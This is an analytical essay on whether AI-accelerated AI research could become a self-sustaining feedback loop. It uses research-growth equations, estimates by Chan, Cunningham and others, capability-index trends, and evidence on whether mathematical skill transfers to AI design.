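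These gains make the researcher "faster" in two senses, since each result comes somewhat sooner and the researcher gets nearly twice as many a year. The field also moves nearly twice as fast only if the extra projects are as valuable as the ones the researcher would have chosen anyway. The new apps that hardly anyone uses suggest that extra projects are often less valuable. Anthropic likewise says that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

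The researcher could also honestly report a gain larger than 1.9-fold. Writing code and choosing what to try used to take 55 hours and now take 20, which is 2.75 times as fast. People asked about AI probably think of this work first and forget the review. Together with some of the overestimation METR found in 2025, this could plausibly explain a median answer of four.

Anthropic's doubling is plausible but not inevitable on this evidence. A company's overall speed-up can exceed that of a single project, because the company can run more projects at once and drop unpromising ones earlier. Anthropic also gains more than most employers would, because much of its work is code and experiments with clear scores. Mathematicians and biologists do a different mix of tasks, so the same models could speed up their fields by much more or much less.

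## Whether faster research feeds on itself

A company whose research speeds up gets better models sooner, and those models may speed up its research further. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and AI's help may grow too slowly to make up for that.

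One question is whether AI progress could reach **self-sustaining acceleration**, meaning that it keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. A one-time doubling of pace, such as METR estimated for Anthropic, would not be enough, because the company could then continue at twice its old speed or slow down again as the problems got harder.

### The growth equation

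Economists often describe technological progress with an equation like this:

(dA/dt)/A = c·S^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means how efficiently software turns computing power into capable AI. The left side is A's growth rate. S is research effort, c is a constant and λ measures the parallel penalty. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0 they never get harder, and at β = 1 each doubling of A halves the growth rate a given effort produces.

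Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, so we can write S = kA, where k is a constant. The equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = c·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises along with A if λ is larger than β, or in other words if λ/β exceeds 1. In this table λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

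| β | λ/β | Months for each of the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 |

Progress continues below the line. In the last row, A still grows 32-fold, but over more than 11 years instead of less than three.

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years. That can't happen, so something the equation leaves out would have to end the acceleration. Chan and colleagues add that researchers have tested such equations only against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the growth considered here.

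### Why harder ideas don't settle the matter

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity was falling in almost every field it examined. Its best-known example is computer chips. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

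This is less discouraging for a feedback loop than it sounds, because the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over the same 43 years. If λ is 1, an 18-fold rise in effort was enough to offset a three-million-fold rise in A, which makes β only about 0.2 and λ/β about 5. Chip progress would have accelerated enormously if research effort had grown as fast as transistor counts. Effort grew far more slowly because a chip with twice as many transistors does not do the work of twice as many chip designers.

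Falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out self-sustaining acceleration, which also depends on how much extra research effort each improvement brings. AI could differ from chips in this respect.

### After full automation

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if AI did all the work of AI research. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, and they urge governments to prepare for one.

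The initial increase in research effort could be huge. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with only thousands at the leading companies, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

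A jump like that would speed up research even if λ/β were below 1, but the gain would fade. To judge whether it would last, Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

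This forecast is much less certain than the arithmetic behind it. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval for λ/β includes values well below 1. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which is a crude measure of how much work people did.

The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, with no parallel penalty. One possible explanation is that chips became more plentiful at the same time, and the estimate counts gains from the extra computing as researchers' output. Chan and colleagues accept that this could make λ/β look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make the ratio look too low.

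Even if the ratio is right, the timing depends on λ. If λ were 0.5 and the ratio stayed the same, β would be 0.36, and progress would take nearly four years to become ten times as fast, instead of a year and a half. That would still be a dramatic acceleration, but institutions would have more than twice as long to respond.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

AI doesn't do all the research yet, so today a given percentage improvement in software raises research effort by a smaller percentage. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how much smaller by measuring AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index and asking how much each extra point would have to raise research effort to keep the acceleration going.

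Their calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which have each roughly tripled every year. In steady growth, λ/β equals the ratio of their growth rates, so it is about 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 1.8 points higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.7, which came out six weeks earlier. At 15% a point, switching to the new model would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by nearly 30%.

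The actual figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they estimated, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be strengthening.

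Several of the numbers could change that conclusion:

- The fourfold gain is probably too high. If the true figure is 2.7-fold, each point was worth only about 6%. People's productivity also overstates the effect on research effort, because experiments are part of that effort too.
- The 9% is an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those was worth 19%, which is above the threshold.
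- Algorithmic efficiency may be growing faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 9%. A tenfold annual gain, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, would lower it to 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself.
- Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would push the threshold back up, because it would mean that each improvement takes more work.

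The calculation is best read as evidence that the loop is not far from the threshold in either direction. Chan and colleagues also say that gains haven't reached the level needed for an explosion, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support.

### What could strengthen or weaken the loop

Cunningham and colleagues list AI's growing share of research work and some forecasts as evidence for an acceleration. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, the combined effect of more computing and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. He works for a company that is trying to automate AI research, so he may be unusually well informed and unusually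 optimistic.

The most concrete evidence on the other side comes from a METR experiment with NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each 1% gain in speed cost roughly $2,500 in human contributors' labour. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the lower branches and then can't reach the rest.

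The agents' results came from a single run on one problem, and better models may find harder improvements. Still, if returns fall this quickly, running more copies of the same model will do little to sustain the feedback loop. Progress would depend on each new model finding improvements that the last one couldn't.

A fixed stock of chips could also weaken the loop. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods of the past decade help mainly in large training runs, better algorithms might achieve little without ever larger runs. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

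In practice, the supply of chips grows, partly because better models earn more money. The 15% threshold leaves out this loop, which could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building factories and data centres. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

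### Whether progress is already accelerating

If the loop were sustaining itself across the industry, the best models should be improving faster and faster. Epoch AI finds instead that the top score on its index has risen in a straight line since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, at about 14 points a year. Splitting the record-setting models in its table into shorter periods gives much the same result:

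| Period | Top score at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 136.6 to 150.0 | 14.8 |
| August to December 2025 | 150.0 to 155.1 | 14.7 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 155.1 to 162.5 | 15.0 |

The companies' spending on chips and staff grew quickly throughout, so the steady rise isn't evidence of a self-sustaining loop. But if ideas were getting harder to find, AI's help may be part of why the rise stayed steady.

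The index has sped up before. According to Epoch AI, its annual gain rose from about 8 points to about 15 in April 2024, roughly when AI companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Models could do very little research then, so a better training method is a more likely cause than a feedback loop.

Epoch's steady line and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled can both be right, because the line follows the best released model from any company and Anthropic was behind for much of the period. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then about 22 a year until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead. Some of that speedup may have come from catching up with OpenAI, which is probably easier than making new advances.

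Such comparisons depend heavily on the dates chosen. If the end point is instead Claude Opus 5, from July, Anthropic's recent pace drops to 18 points a year. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own version of the index, also reports that the company's pace up to Claude Mythos Preview had risen 1.9-fold or 4.3-fold, depending on which model marked the start of the faster period.

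In November Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed a safety threshold that depends on how much the model speeds up the company's own work. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Anthropic could not be confident of this only days after METR published its estimate. His objection is reasonable, since METR had tested an early version of a closely related model.

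Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the data, citing the slow growth of OpenAI's own 80% time horizon between June and October. A rapidly strengthening feedback loop should have pushed the horizon above METR's trend. But four months is a short time, and OpenAI paused some of its training during those months, so his evidence is stronger against an explosion already under way than against one in 2027 or 2028.

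### Whether skill at mathematics carries over to AI design

The autumn's proofs came from AI companies' own language models, which raises the question of whether a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can also design a better model. Some people expect skill at tasks a computer can test to carry over to model design, while others think it will mostly stay within abstract fields such as mathematics.

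Companies train these models in mathematics and coding by rewarding answers that a computer has checked. Chan and colleagues argue that this method also suits AI research, because agents can quickly test many changes and see which ones help. The method also reduces the need for human writing, which matters because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028.

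Recent models have improved in several testable fields at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that one underlying model solved two open problems in black-hole physics, designed three working electronic devices and made substantial progress on robotics tests. The model also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which had taken an AI model 11 days in September. These are the company's own examples, and Anthropic could have trained the model separately for each field, so they don't prove that learning mathematics made it better at electronics.

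The case against transfer is that a model can get much better at testable work and hardly better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the more likely outcome in the near term. AI might solve famous problems in mathematics while progress stayed slow in messier fields. Within AI research, agents might likewise keep raising benchmark scores but still have poor judgement about which large ideas to pursue.

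Some evidence shows this division within a single model. In a biology exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing papers and analysing data, but Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the originality of minor variations on existing work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which helped mathematicians simplify the Landau–Siegel proof, still fails some research debugging tasks that OpenAI's staff can finish in hours or days.

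The feedback loop needs only a model that is good at improving AI. So even if models remain skilled only in fields where their work can be tested, the loop can still run on the parts of AI design that are quick to test. New architectures take much longer to test than proofs, so a model gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes on them.

If AI can improve only some parts of the process, the likely result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress is rapid for a while and then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other parts too. By the logic of Amdahl's law, if the cost of training a model is split evenly between two necessary processes and AI can improve only one, it can at most halve the total cost.

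A system searching only for higher benchmark scores could accidentally discover, for example, a way for models to learn from a handful of examples while they work. Cunningham and colleagues think a discovery like that could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Neither they nor Chan and colleagues measure whether the models that improve most at mathematics also improve most at AI research, which would test transfer more directly than a list of impressive results.
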